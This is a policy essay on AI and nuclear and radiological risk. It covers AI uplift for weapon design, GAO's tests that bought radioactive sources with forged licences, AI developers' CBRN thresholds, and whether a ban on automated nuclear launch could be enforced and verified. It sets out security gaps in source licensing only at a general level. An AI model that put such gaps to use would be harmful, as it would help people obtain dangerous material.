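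But Livermore hired selectively, and Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When asked, he suggested that another three could not have produced the design. Nobody built the device, either. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. Scholars call what blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from working beside others. The experiment shows that talented people could produce a design on paper, but it is weak evidence that ordinary physicists could do the same, and even weaker evidence that a group could build the device.

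### States with material and groups without it

A state that already has plutonium probably also has physicists as good as Livermore's. AI might save them part of those three years but would rarely determine whether they succeeded. A group with no fissile material can't use even a perfect design. AI help with design would matter most to a group that had somehow obtained material but could not recruit first-rate scientists. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought terrorists could succeed if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. A good AI model might provide some of that technical skill.

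A group's chance of getting a weapon is its chance of obtaining the material multiplied by its chance of building a working device once it has the material.

| Situation | Obtains the material | Succeeds, given the material | Gets a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI helps with the design | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI helps with the design, but better security makes theft ten times less likely | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |

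The scarcity of material keeps the total risk low in every row, but AI still makes the risk five times higher in this example. Scarcity alone therefore does not show that knowledge adds little. The sceptics have a better argument in the last row, where tighter security more than cancels the effect of AI.

There is also a limit to what knowledge can add. Since the chance of success can't exceed 100%, AI help with the design can multiply the risk by at most:

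1 ÷ (chance of success without AI)

The limit is ten for the group in the table, but it might be close to one for a team as capable as Livermore's. The same model could therefore help a mediocre group a great deal and a competent state hardly at all.

### Radioactive sources

Radiological devices take much less knowledge than nuclear weapons, so AI has less to add. If a group that already had a strong source would succeed 80% of the time without AI, perfect advice could raise its chance of success by only a quarter, from 80% to 100%. The sceptics' claim that AI's answers matter little is therefore strongest for radiological devices. But they have the least reason to be confident that the material is scarce, because hospitals, factories and universities use radioactive sources every day.

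The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 40 states that share its work oversee about 80,000 of the more dangerous quantities of radioactive material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). The categories come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and rank a source by comparing its quantity with the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone. The United States endorsed the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources in 2003. The table combines the definitions and controls in the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) with the descriptions of harm in the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

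| Category | Quantity, compared with the smallest that can permanently injure | Effect on someone close to the unshielded source | Main US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1,000 times | Injury likely within minutes; possible death within an hour | Background checks, continuous monitoring, national tracking, licence check with the regulator |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 times | Injury possible within minutes to hours; possible death within hours to days | The same |
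| 3 | 1 to 10 times | Injury possible after several hours; death unlikely | A general duty to keep the source secure |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | A general duty to keep the source secure |

Anyone who wants to possess a category 3 source or larger needs a licence from the NRC or from one of the 40 states. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security for the two highest categories, and in 2013 it gathered those orders into a single rule, Part 37.

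Federal agencies disagree about whether category 3 needs the same treatment. The NRC judges a source's danger by the prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries it could cause. The NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security also count evacuation, clean-up and economic loss, which GAO calls the most substantial effects of a dirty bomb. Homeland Security officials think a device using any of the top three categories would be unlikely to kill anyone through radiation. They also think an attacker is more likely to use category 3 material than anything stronger, because it is common and less well protected. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that its rules already provide for the safe and secure use of radioactive sources "regardless of their category".

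That position is defensible for an agency concerned with health, but it is hard to reconcile with the $1 billion damage threshold in the state AI laws. A developer in California has to consider the economic harm of a radiological attack, while the federal agency that regulates the radioactive source ignores most of that harm when it writes security rules.

### Forged licences and looser rules

GAO has repeatedly tested whether licensing stops the wrong people from buying radioactive sources. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy category 3 material from two American vendors. They refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the shippers and vendors. According to the NRC, a third order failed because the forgery was spotted. In 2007 and 2016, investigators altered genuine licences and got sellers to agree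 to supply dangerous quantities of radioactive material. These tests are too few to estimate how often a fraud would work, but they show that the weakness lasted at least 15 years.

GAO asked the NRC to immediately require vendors to check category 3 licences with the regulator, and to make the licences harder to forge. The NRC agreed to write a rule requiring the checks and expected to have it by late 2023. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, which ended the proposal. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on digital security features for licences, and now expects to finish testing them in early 2027. By GAO's count in 2024, the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive material that auditors had made to it since 2012.

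In April 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen its rules for the two most dangerous categories, following President Trump's order of May 2025 to overhaul all its regulations. The NRC would:

- stop requiring a new background check every ten years for staff with unescorted access;
- stop requiring weekly checks that category 2 material is still there;
- drop the separate programme for maintaining and testing alarms;
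- require refresher training and contact with local police every three years instead of every year, unless something important changes.

The NRC argues that these duties overlap with others. Licensees would still have to monitor their material and respond to any unauthorised removal, so they would need working alarms. Many category 2 devices are in daily use, so someone would soon notice a missing one. And since 2013 no repeat background check has led a licensee to revoke anyone's access.

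The first argument is reasonable, although a duty to keep alarms working is easier to enforce if someone has to test them on a schedule. The second does not cover a device in storage. The third rests on a short record, because people first vetted after the rule took effect in March 2013 were not due for another check until 2023 at the earliest. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. It would be odd to relax control of material now if the United States means to rely on it as its main defence against people who use AI to plan attacks.

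### Fraud, hacking and insiders

AI could weaken these controls by helping people commit fraud, even if it taught them no nuclear physics. It could make false documents and correspondence easier to produce and more convincing. But GAO's investigators succeeded with publicly available tools months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI would mostly worsen an existing weakness. The remedy is for vendors to check with the regulator. They don't need to detect AI's involvement to do this, because they would rely on official records rather than the quality of the documents.

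Better checks would make the records they rely on a more attractive target. The NRC's verification system draws on a database of licences and another that tracks sources, and a model good at hacking could help someone tamper with either. Current AI policy addresses this danger better than the others, though only indirectly, through measures against hacking in general. Executive Order 14409 offers tests for hacking ability, the state laws on frontier models cover cyberattacks, and OpenAI sets a threshold for models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

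AI makes the least difference when the attacker is an insider. GAO reports that Homeland Security considers employees with authorised access the people most likely to attempt a dirty bomb attack. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace. According to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a nearby shopping mall. Someone in his position already has access and training, so a refusal from an AI model would not be much of an obstacle, but background checks and a prompt count of the devices might be.

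The AI laws barely cover the purchase of material. The three state laws cover expert help in the "creation or release" of a weapon. On the most natural reading, that excludes buying a radioactive source with a forged licence, although a prosecutor could call the purchase a step towards creation. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, covered help to "acquire" a weapon, and the EU's code of practice covers help with materials. None of the American AI bills would require a vendor to check a licence.

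Congress could fix that outside AI law. GAO has suggested that Congress direct the NRC to consider economic damage, track category 3 sources nationally and tighten the checks on category 3 licences. Congress could do this in the annual NDAA. The act for fiscal 2019 addressed a related problem by setting a goal of ending the use of caesium machines for treating donated blood by 2027. The NNSA helps hospitals pay for replacements that contain no radioactive material, so that once the caesium is removed, nobody can obtain it from the hospital by fraud, hacking or theft, whether or not they use AI.

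### How AI developers treat nuclear risk

Developers' policies have moved towards the sceptics' view. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons as a "tracked" category, so the company tests each major model against set thresholds and prepares safeguards before a model crosses them. It lists nuclear and radiological threats as a "research" category, which has no thresholds. If a model turned out to give significant help with nuclear or radiological weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

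A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The harm must be:

- plausible, with a causal path that runs through advanced AI;
- measurable with tests;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021;
- immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI does not explain which criteria nuclear and radiological threats fail. A nuclear weapon easily passes on severity but probably fails on measurement, because the answers are classified. A radiological device probably fails on severity, and perhaps also on novelty, since people could have built one in 2021.

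Anthropic has made a similar change. An earlier edition of its policy set thresholds for all four types of CBRN weapon. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July names only chemical and biological weapons in its weapons thresholds. A separate threshold for AI that automates research mentions "weapons development", but the tests for it focus mainly on research into AI itself. Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025 kept a combined CBRN threshold, which doesn't show how much of the work concerns nuclear weapons.

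| Policy | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two thresholds, with safeguards for each | Research only |
| OpenAI, framework for California and EU law | Two upper tiers, for help to novices and to experts | In the CBRN category, but with no upper tier of their own |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Included in the CBRN thresholds | Included in the CBRN thresholds |
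| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Not named in the weapons thresholds |

The published tests follow the same pattern. The contents list of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 still had an entry on CBRN risks, while the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes evaluations for chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can also examine some of the chemical and biological work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* discusses human-run and automated tests of whether the model could replace rare experts, including an RNA sequence design task. No comparable public review of a nuclear test seems to exist. The main published nuclear figures come from the classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built, and they measure how well a filter recognises a worrying conversation, not what the model itself knows.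 Official reports don't fill the gap, since the CBRN finding in the one Governor Newsom commissioned covers all four types of weapon together.

The lower priority given to nuclear risk does not show that experts agree the risk is low. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary otherwise critical of the company, accepts that priority because its author considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats. That is a sound reason for a company to spend most of its testing budget on biology. But OpenAI gives two different reasons for its own approach. It says that fissile material is hard to get, which would make the risk low, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, which would mean the company does not know how high the risk is.

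Neither reason applies well to radiological devices, which need no fissile material and involve little classified knowledge. Yet a radiological attack could easily exceed the $1 billion in damage that OpenAI's framework treats as severe. The company promises to keep developing its analysis of both threats, but its explanation covers only nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses this framework to comply with California's law, which confirms that a developer can address nuclear weapons in about a paragraph.

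### Help for states and well-funded groups

The best reply to the sceptics is that obtaining material also takes knowledge. Fissile material is scarce largely because making it is a difficult industrial project. A government that wants its own supply must buy equipment despite export controls, operate complicated plants and work out why they fail. A model that helped with procurement or troubleshooting could make the material easier to obtain. If AI doubled the chance of obtaining material in the earlier example, as well as helping with the design, the overall risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

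Developers have taken this possibility seriously. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". OpenAI's research category covers models that speed up nuclear development "while remaining undetected". A programme that replaced some of its experts with AI might be harder for foreign intelligence agencies to find, because fewer people could reveal it. Livermore's imaginary country needed several hundred people to produce its plutonium.

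Still, the reply rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because no public study appears to measure how much AI helps with enrichment engineering or nuclear procurement. A state advised by AI would still need buildings, electricity and imported parts, all of which leave traces. A state with hundreds of trained engineers may also gain less from a general-purpose model than a small team would. Countries with money and some industry but few nuclear specialists would probably benefit most.

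A developer could define the nuclear risk by adapting Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. For a nuclear programme, the developer would have to assume a budget far above the millions of dollars that Anthropic has in mind. The test would also focus on engineering problems rather than bomb design, where Livermore's physicists needed the least help.

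### Repeating the experiment

The NNSA could test much of this by running the Nth Country Experiment again inside a classified facility. It would give teams of physicists with no weapons experience the same open literature, and also give half of the teams an AI model. Some teams should be made up of physicists with ordinary rather than brilliant records, because Frank doubted that ordinary physicists could have succeeded. Weapons designers would grade the results without knowing which teams had used the model.

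Suppose ten teams worked with the model and ten without it, and seven of the teams with the model produced a credible design but only one of the teams without it did. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Twenty teams working at Livermore's pace would need about 60 person-years, so the NNSA would probably set shorter problems. It should delete or lock away whatever the teams produced.

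A second, more important exercise would have engineers diagnose faults in simulated fuel-cycle plants, again with and without AI, while export-control officials tried to detect simulated purchases. If AI made the engineers much faster or the purchases much harder to detect, the sceptics would lose their main argument, because it relies on a constraint that AI would be loosening. If AI helped only with weapon design, rules on AI answers would still have some value against a group with stolen material, but better security at storage sites should be funded first. If AI helped with none of these, Congress could reasonably leave nuclear knowledge to the existing secrecy laws, though it would have to repeat the exercise as models improved.

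For radiological devices, GAO could repeat its licence tests with some investigators using an AI model. GAO's earlier purchases already justify checking every category 3 licence with the regulator, and the case would be stronger if investigators with the model deceived many more vendors than those without it.

The NNSA could publish whether the teams with AI did better, and by roughly how much, without revealing any secrets. Similarly, when Frank introduced the classified briefings on the original experiment, he said anyone could know that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded.

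## Whether limits can be enforced at home and checked abroad

A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons has to stop a prohibited system while engineers are still designing, buying or testing it, because punishing the officials who installed it would help nobody once it had started a nuclear war. Building such a system would probably take years and leave contracts, designs and test logs. Almost all of these records would be secret, though, and most of the people cleared to read them would work for the department that had broken the law.

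### How Congress would find out

The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which limit information to named people, even among those with top-secret clearances. The defence secretary must report on these programmes to Congress every year and give the defence committees 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For some programmes, the secretary can leave details out of the report and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four panels that handle defence policy and spending. Only eight members of Congress might therefore know about an automatic launch system, and they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues.

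The notice rule also covers programmes, not what their software does. If the Pentagon added a launch function to an existing command network through an update, its lawyers could argue that no new programme had begun. The budget might not change either, so a committee aide would see nothing odd in the spending tables. Congress could require notice of any such function, whichever programme contained it.

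Test records would be better evidence than budgets. Before relying on automatic launch, engineers would have to run the whole sequence at least once with no person in it, and it would be hard to give an innocent explanation for the log of that run. The Pentagon's operational testing office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, but its job is to find out whether a system works rather than whether it is legal.

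The annual assessments of U.S. nuclear warheads are a good model for a stronger check. Every year the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM each assess the state of the warheads in writing, and the president must send their reports to Congress unchanged. Congress could also require the commander to state whether any software in nuclear command can decide on or carry out a launch without a person. A commander who wanted to hide a breach would then have to sign a false statement every year, which most officers would refuse to do.

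The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and question staff. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operational plans, which would certainly include nuclear plans. Congress must then receive an explanation, which would be a useful warning. However, the legal protections for inspectors general do not reliably prevent their removal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

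### What would happen to the officials

A spending bar like the one in the 2023 bill is enforced through the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials from spending money that Congress has not made available. An agency that breaks the Act must immediately report the breach to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can be suspended without pay or dismissed, and they can be imprisoned for up to two years if they acted knowingly and wilfully. Apparently, nobody has been convicted under the Act.

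A case from 2014 suggests what would happen if the president supported the breach. The Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending bar required. GAO found that the Pentagon had broken both the bar and the Antideficiency Act by spending nearly $1 million on the transfer. The administration replied that waiting would have endangered the soldier and interfered with the president's constitutional powers. No official is known to have lost a job over it. A president who had approved an automatic launch system would make much the same argument, and would have a stronger claim to be acting as commander in chief.

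The Senate committee's clause for the fiscal 2027 defence act would be even harder to enforce. It is a flat prohibition that does not restrict spending, so an official who ignored it would not obviously violate the Antideficiency Act. Service members could face a court martial for disobeying a regulation that implemented the ban, but the Pentagon would first have to write that regulation and then choose to prosecute its own people. Congress should add a spending bar to the clause, and would be wise to repeat it in the annual appropriations act, since the 2014 finding rested on a bar in such an act.

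Private citizens could not enforce the limits by suing. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own, and a fear of nuclear war that everybody shares does not count. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who suspected the government of intercepting their calls could not sue, because they could not show that it had done so or was about to. Anyone who suspected that a secret launch program existed would have the same difficulty, and the government could also use its right to withhold state secrets from a trial.

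Members of Congress do only slightly better. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by 31 of them over the air war in Kosovo, reasoning that Congress had other ways to stop the president. A whole chamber has a better chance when money is at stake. In 2020 the same court let the House of Representatives sue over spending on a border wall, but the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had ended.

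In practice, Congress would have to enforce the ban itself by holding hearings, withholding funds and delaying promotions. The Pentagon takes these powers seriously, but they work only if someone discovers a violation in time, so the annual statement from STRATCOM's commander would strengthen the ban more than a longer prison sentence would.

### What other nuclear powers have promised

The widest international promise is in a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France wrote in 2022 for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording is almost the same as in the Pentagon's posture review that year, so the promise also covers warning and advice but leaves "critical" undefined.

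The United States has not always defended this wording abroad. The State Department included it in a February 2023 declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version it opened for other countries to sign that November.

Britain's 2022 defence strategy for AI makes a narrower commitment, promising that whatever use the country makes of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". This allows AI in warning and planning as long as the prime minister makes the decisions. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee went much further, asking the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The committee accepted that AI might improve early warning and protect these networks from hackers, but it worried about poisoned training data, faster crises and users mistaking a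 statistical guess for a fact.

In reply, the government restated its policy and encouraged other nuclear powers to match it, but did not adopt the total ban the committee proposed. The committee's worries were well founded, but its remedy was too broad. A total ban would cover a program that finds a route through a damaged network or flags a suspicious alarm, and would be even harder to check than a ban on automatic launch. The government could still have offered something in between, such as a promise to keep its sources of warning independent of one another.

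China has spoken about human control of AI for years without saying much about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it called for weapons to remain under human control, and in 2023 it proposed global principles that would always keep AI under human control. About 60 governments endorsed a plan for responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024, which included a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed.

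China has been more specific about weapons knowledge. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published by a national standards committee in September 2024, warns that AI could help non-experts design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This closely resembles the language of President Biden's 2023 executive order. The framework advises developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets, and a second edition in 2025 added a warning about models that retrieve weapons knowledge from outside sources. The framework is guidance with no penalties of its own, and it does not separately name radiological devices.

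Foreign governments can at least test this part of China's policy. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the NNSA can download and test the models, whereas nobody outside the country can download China's early-warning software.

Russia has made no comparable promise about AI. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but doesn't address which machines may inform him. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire. The system thus kept people in the sequence, but they acted on authority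 that others had given them in advance.

India's published doctrine of 2003 lets only the political leadership authorise nuclear retaliation and does not mention AI. Pakistan has long supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI shortens the time for decisions and makes force easier to use. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may refer to officers with standing orders, but foreign planners can't safely rule out that it refers to software.

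### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to publish policies confirming that control. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.

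The three Western governments were probably not voting against human control, since they had promised nearly the same thing in 2022. They had consistently treated the subject as a matter for their own policy, and they wanted to keep using AI in warning and planning, which the resolution treated mainly as a source of danger. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and that talks on military AI belong in a Geneva forum on autonomous weapons, where decisions need consensus. Although these positions are coherent, voting no was a mistake for the Western three. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the three could easily have repeated their promise, and voting no let other governments doubt it.

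The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026 was another suitable place to widen the 2022 promise, since the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers all attend. But a single government can block the final text, as Russia did in 2022, and even an agreed text is only a political commitment. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so a promise made there would not cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

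### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Biden and President Xi reached the clearest understanding between rivals in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary included the same point. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes the understanding as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months of reported Chinese resistance.

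The understanding covers only the decision. It came at a bad time for follow-up, because Biden had two months left in office and official talks on nuclear arms had stalled. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, neither government's summary explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

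The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

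Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The narrower version is more plausible because the United States already has defensive weapons that can fire at incoming missiles by themselves, and Pentagon officials want more of them.

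Neither government's reported account of the AI understanding mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent brought up nuclear proliferation only as a separate subject of the talks, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives a fuller version of the Chinese summary, in which Xi calls for closer coordination to keep AI under human control at all times.

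The accounts also differ on what happened. Bessent described an agreement about military operations, while the Chinese summary reports a proposal from Xi about AI in general, in words much like those China had used since 2023. Trump's remarks don't show which account is right. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when a reporter asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

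A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so Bessent's wording would cover one if both governments accept it. But a human can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. An officer who turned a key on a computer's instructions would satisfy Bessent's wording, and so might a president who had switched on an automatic system a week earlier. The 2024 wording is better because it names nuclear weapons and requires human control.

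On the same day as the Trump–Xi meeting, the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration". They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* lists contents ranging from petroleum supplies to the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

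| Promise | Who made it | Names nuclear weapons alongside AI or human control? | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | Yes | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, Bessent's account | United States, China | No | Probably not |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, Chinese summary | Xi, as a proposal | No | Unclear |
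| Peace declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Apparently not | No |

Neither the United States nor China appears to have withdrawn the 2024 understanding, so the vaguer 2026 statement does not necessarily replace it. But an official in either country who wanted to loosen the rule could now cite the later statement, which omits nuclear weapons. The two governments could prevent that by repeating the sentence from Lima in the next round of their AI dialogue.

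### Counting warheads and inspecting software

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. This is partly carelessness, but a promise about software is also far harder to check than one about weapons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows how countries can check limits on physical objects. It capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its nose, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. Between visits, the two countries used satellites to watch each other's silos and submarine ports. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February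 2026.

Inspectors don't have to look at everything to catch a cheat. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 10 of them. If inspectors examine 18 missiles at random, they have a good chance of finding at least one of the 10:

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(82, 10) ÷ C(100, 10) ≈ 88%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result depends on the missiles staying as they are after inspectors announce a visit. Removing warheads takes time, heavy equipment and a convoy that a satellite might see, but technicians could replace an illegal program with a legal one in minutes and change it back after the inspectors left. The chance of finding the illegal program would then be close to zero, even if inspectors examined every computer in the country.

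Secrecy makes limits even harder to check abroad. An inspector who could read another country's warning software closely enough to find a launch function would also learn how to fool or disable the software, and no nuclear power would allow that. Trump rejected a much milder form of openness in September, when he said of AI cooperation with China, "I'm not looking to open it up," CBS News reported.

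Even if a country gives inspectors honest access, they might not be able to tell whether humans control its launch decisions. The same program can rank options for a president or send the top option straight to the missile crews, depending on how it is configured and connected. Inspectors also can't tell from seeing an officer at a console whether that officer would ever disagree with the program.

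### Partial checks

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed in 2021 that nuclear powers keep strict human control over launches and ban uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would be easier to check, because satellites and spies have a reasonable chance of finding a new kind of submarine or aircraft. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with no crew, would be a difficult case. Russia is unlikely to give it up, and a person might still order it to sea, but it would have to steer itself for days while carrying a warhead.

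Governments could also rely on hardware. If a launch circuit physically needs two people to turn keys, inspectors could examine the switches while covers hid the surrounding equipment, much as in past warhead inspections. Inspectors would then be able to confirm that this route to a launch needs people, but not that it is the only route.

A country could also let others check that its launch software had not changed, without revealing the code. It would first hand over a digital fingerprint of the software, which is a short string of characters produced by a standard mathematical function. Changing even one letter of the program would produce a completely different string, so a trusted device could later confirm that the software in use still matched the fingerprint.

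A matching fingerprint shows that the program has not changed, but it doesn't show that the program was harmless to begin with or rule out a second computer nearby. Both countries would have to trust the measuring device, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Warning software also needs frequent repairs, and each repair would change the fingerprint and lead to a new dispute. The method might work for the small, rarely changed program that checks launch codes, but probably not for a large AI model that analyses satellite data.

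Countries can exchange information about accidents without opening anything to inspection. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Such a notification could expose a false alarm caused by an AI program. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement, although the AI incident channel and the military memorandum promised in September could provide one. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the United States, China and Russia while in Shenzhen.

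China is much more likely to accept a hotline than inspections. It insists that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts limits on its own 600 or so. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage. A promise about human control does not depend on the size of an arsenal, so China could make one without conceding anything in that dispute.

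### What an unchecked promise is worth

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard example of the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly two decades.

A country gains less by cheating on a limit on automatic nuclear launch than on a ban on biological weapons. A secret launch system can't deter an attack, because the enemy doesn't know it exists. An unreliable system also endangers the country that owns it, since a false launch would bring retaliation. Most governments therefore have their own reasons to keep a person in charge, and a promise to do so needs less checking than one that goes against their interests.

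Perimeter complicates this argument. The Soviet Union kept it secret for years, which made it a poor deterrent, but some of the people who worked on it said it was also meant to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an unconfirmed warning, since they would know that retaliation was certain. A country that feared a surprise attack on its leadership might want a modern version for the same reason, and might hide it. China has more reason to consider such a system than the United States does, because its arsenal is smaller and perhaps easier to destroy in a first strike.

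Even so, an unverified promise can do some good inside the government that makes it. An engineer ordered to remove the last human step can object that the president promised not to, and a rival ministry can cite the promise in a budget dispute. Such a promise is likely to matter more in Washington than in Beijing or Moscow, because US officials can also take their objections to Congress.

The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming their missiles at each other shows the limits of such promises. Neither country could check that the other had complied, and either could restore its old targets within minutes. The agreement made an accidental launch somewhat less dangerous, because a missile fired by mistake might have landed in the ocean, but it would have been foolish to change war plans because of it. A promise about AI is worth having but deserves about the same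 confidence, and American planners should not rely on it to assume that a Russian or Chinese warning is free of machine error.

An American launch ban need not wait for verification, because it would guard against American errors whatever China does. A public law would also give foreign governments more evidence than a summit statement does. They could read its text, follow the hearings and see whether STRATCOM's commander signed the annual statement. They could not inspect the software, but they would know that the commander would risk his or her career by lying about it.
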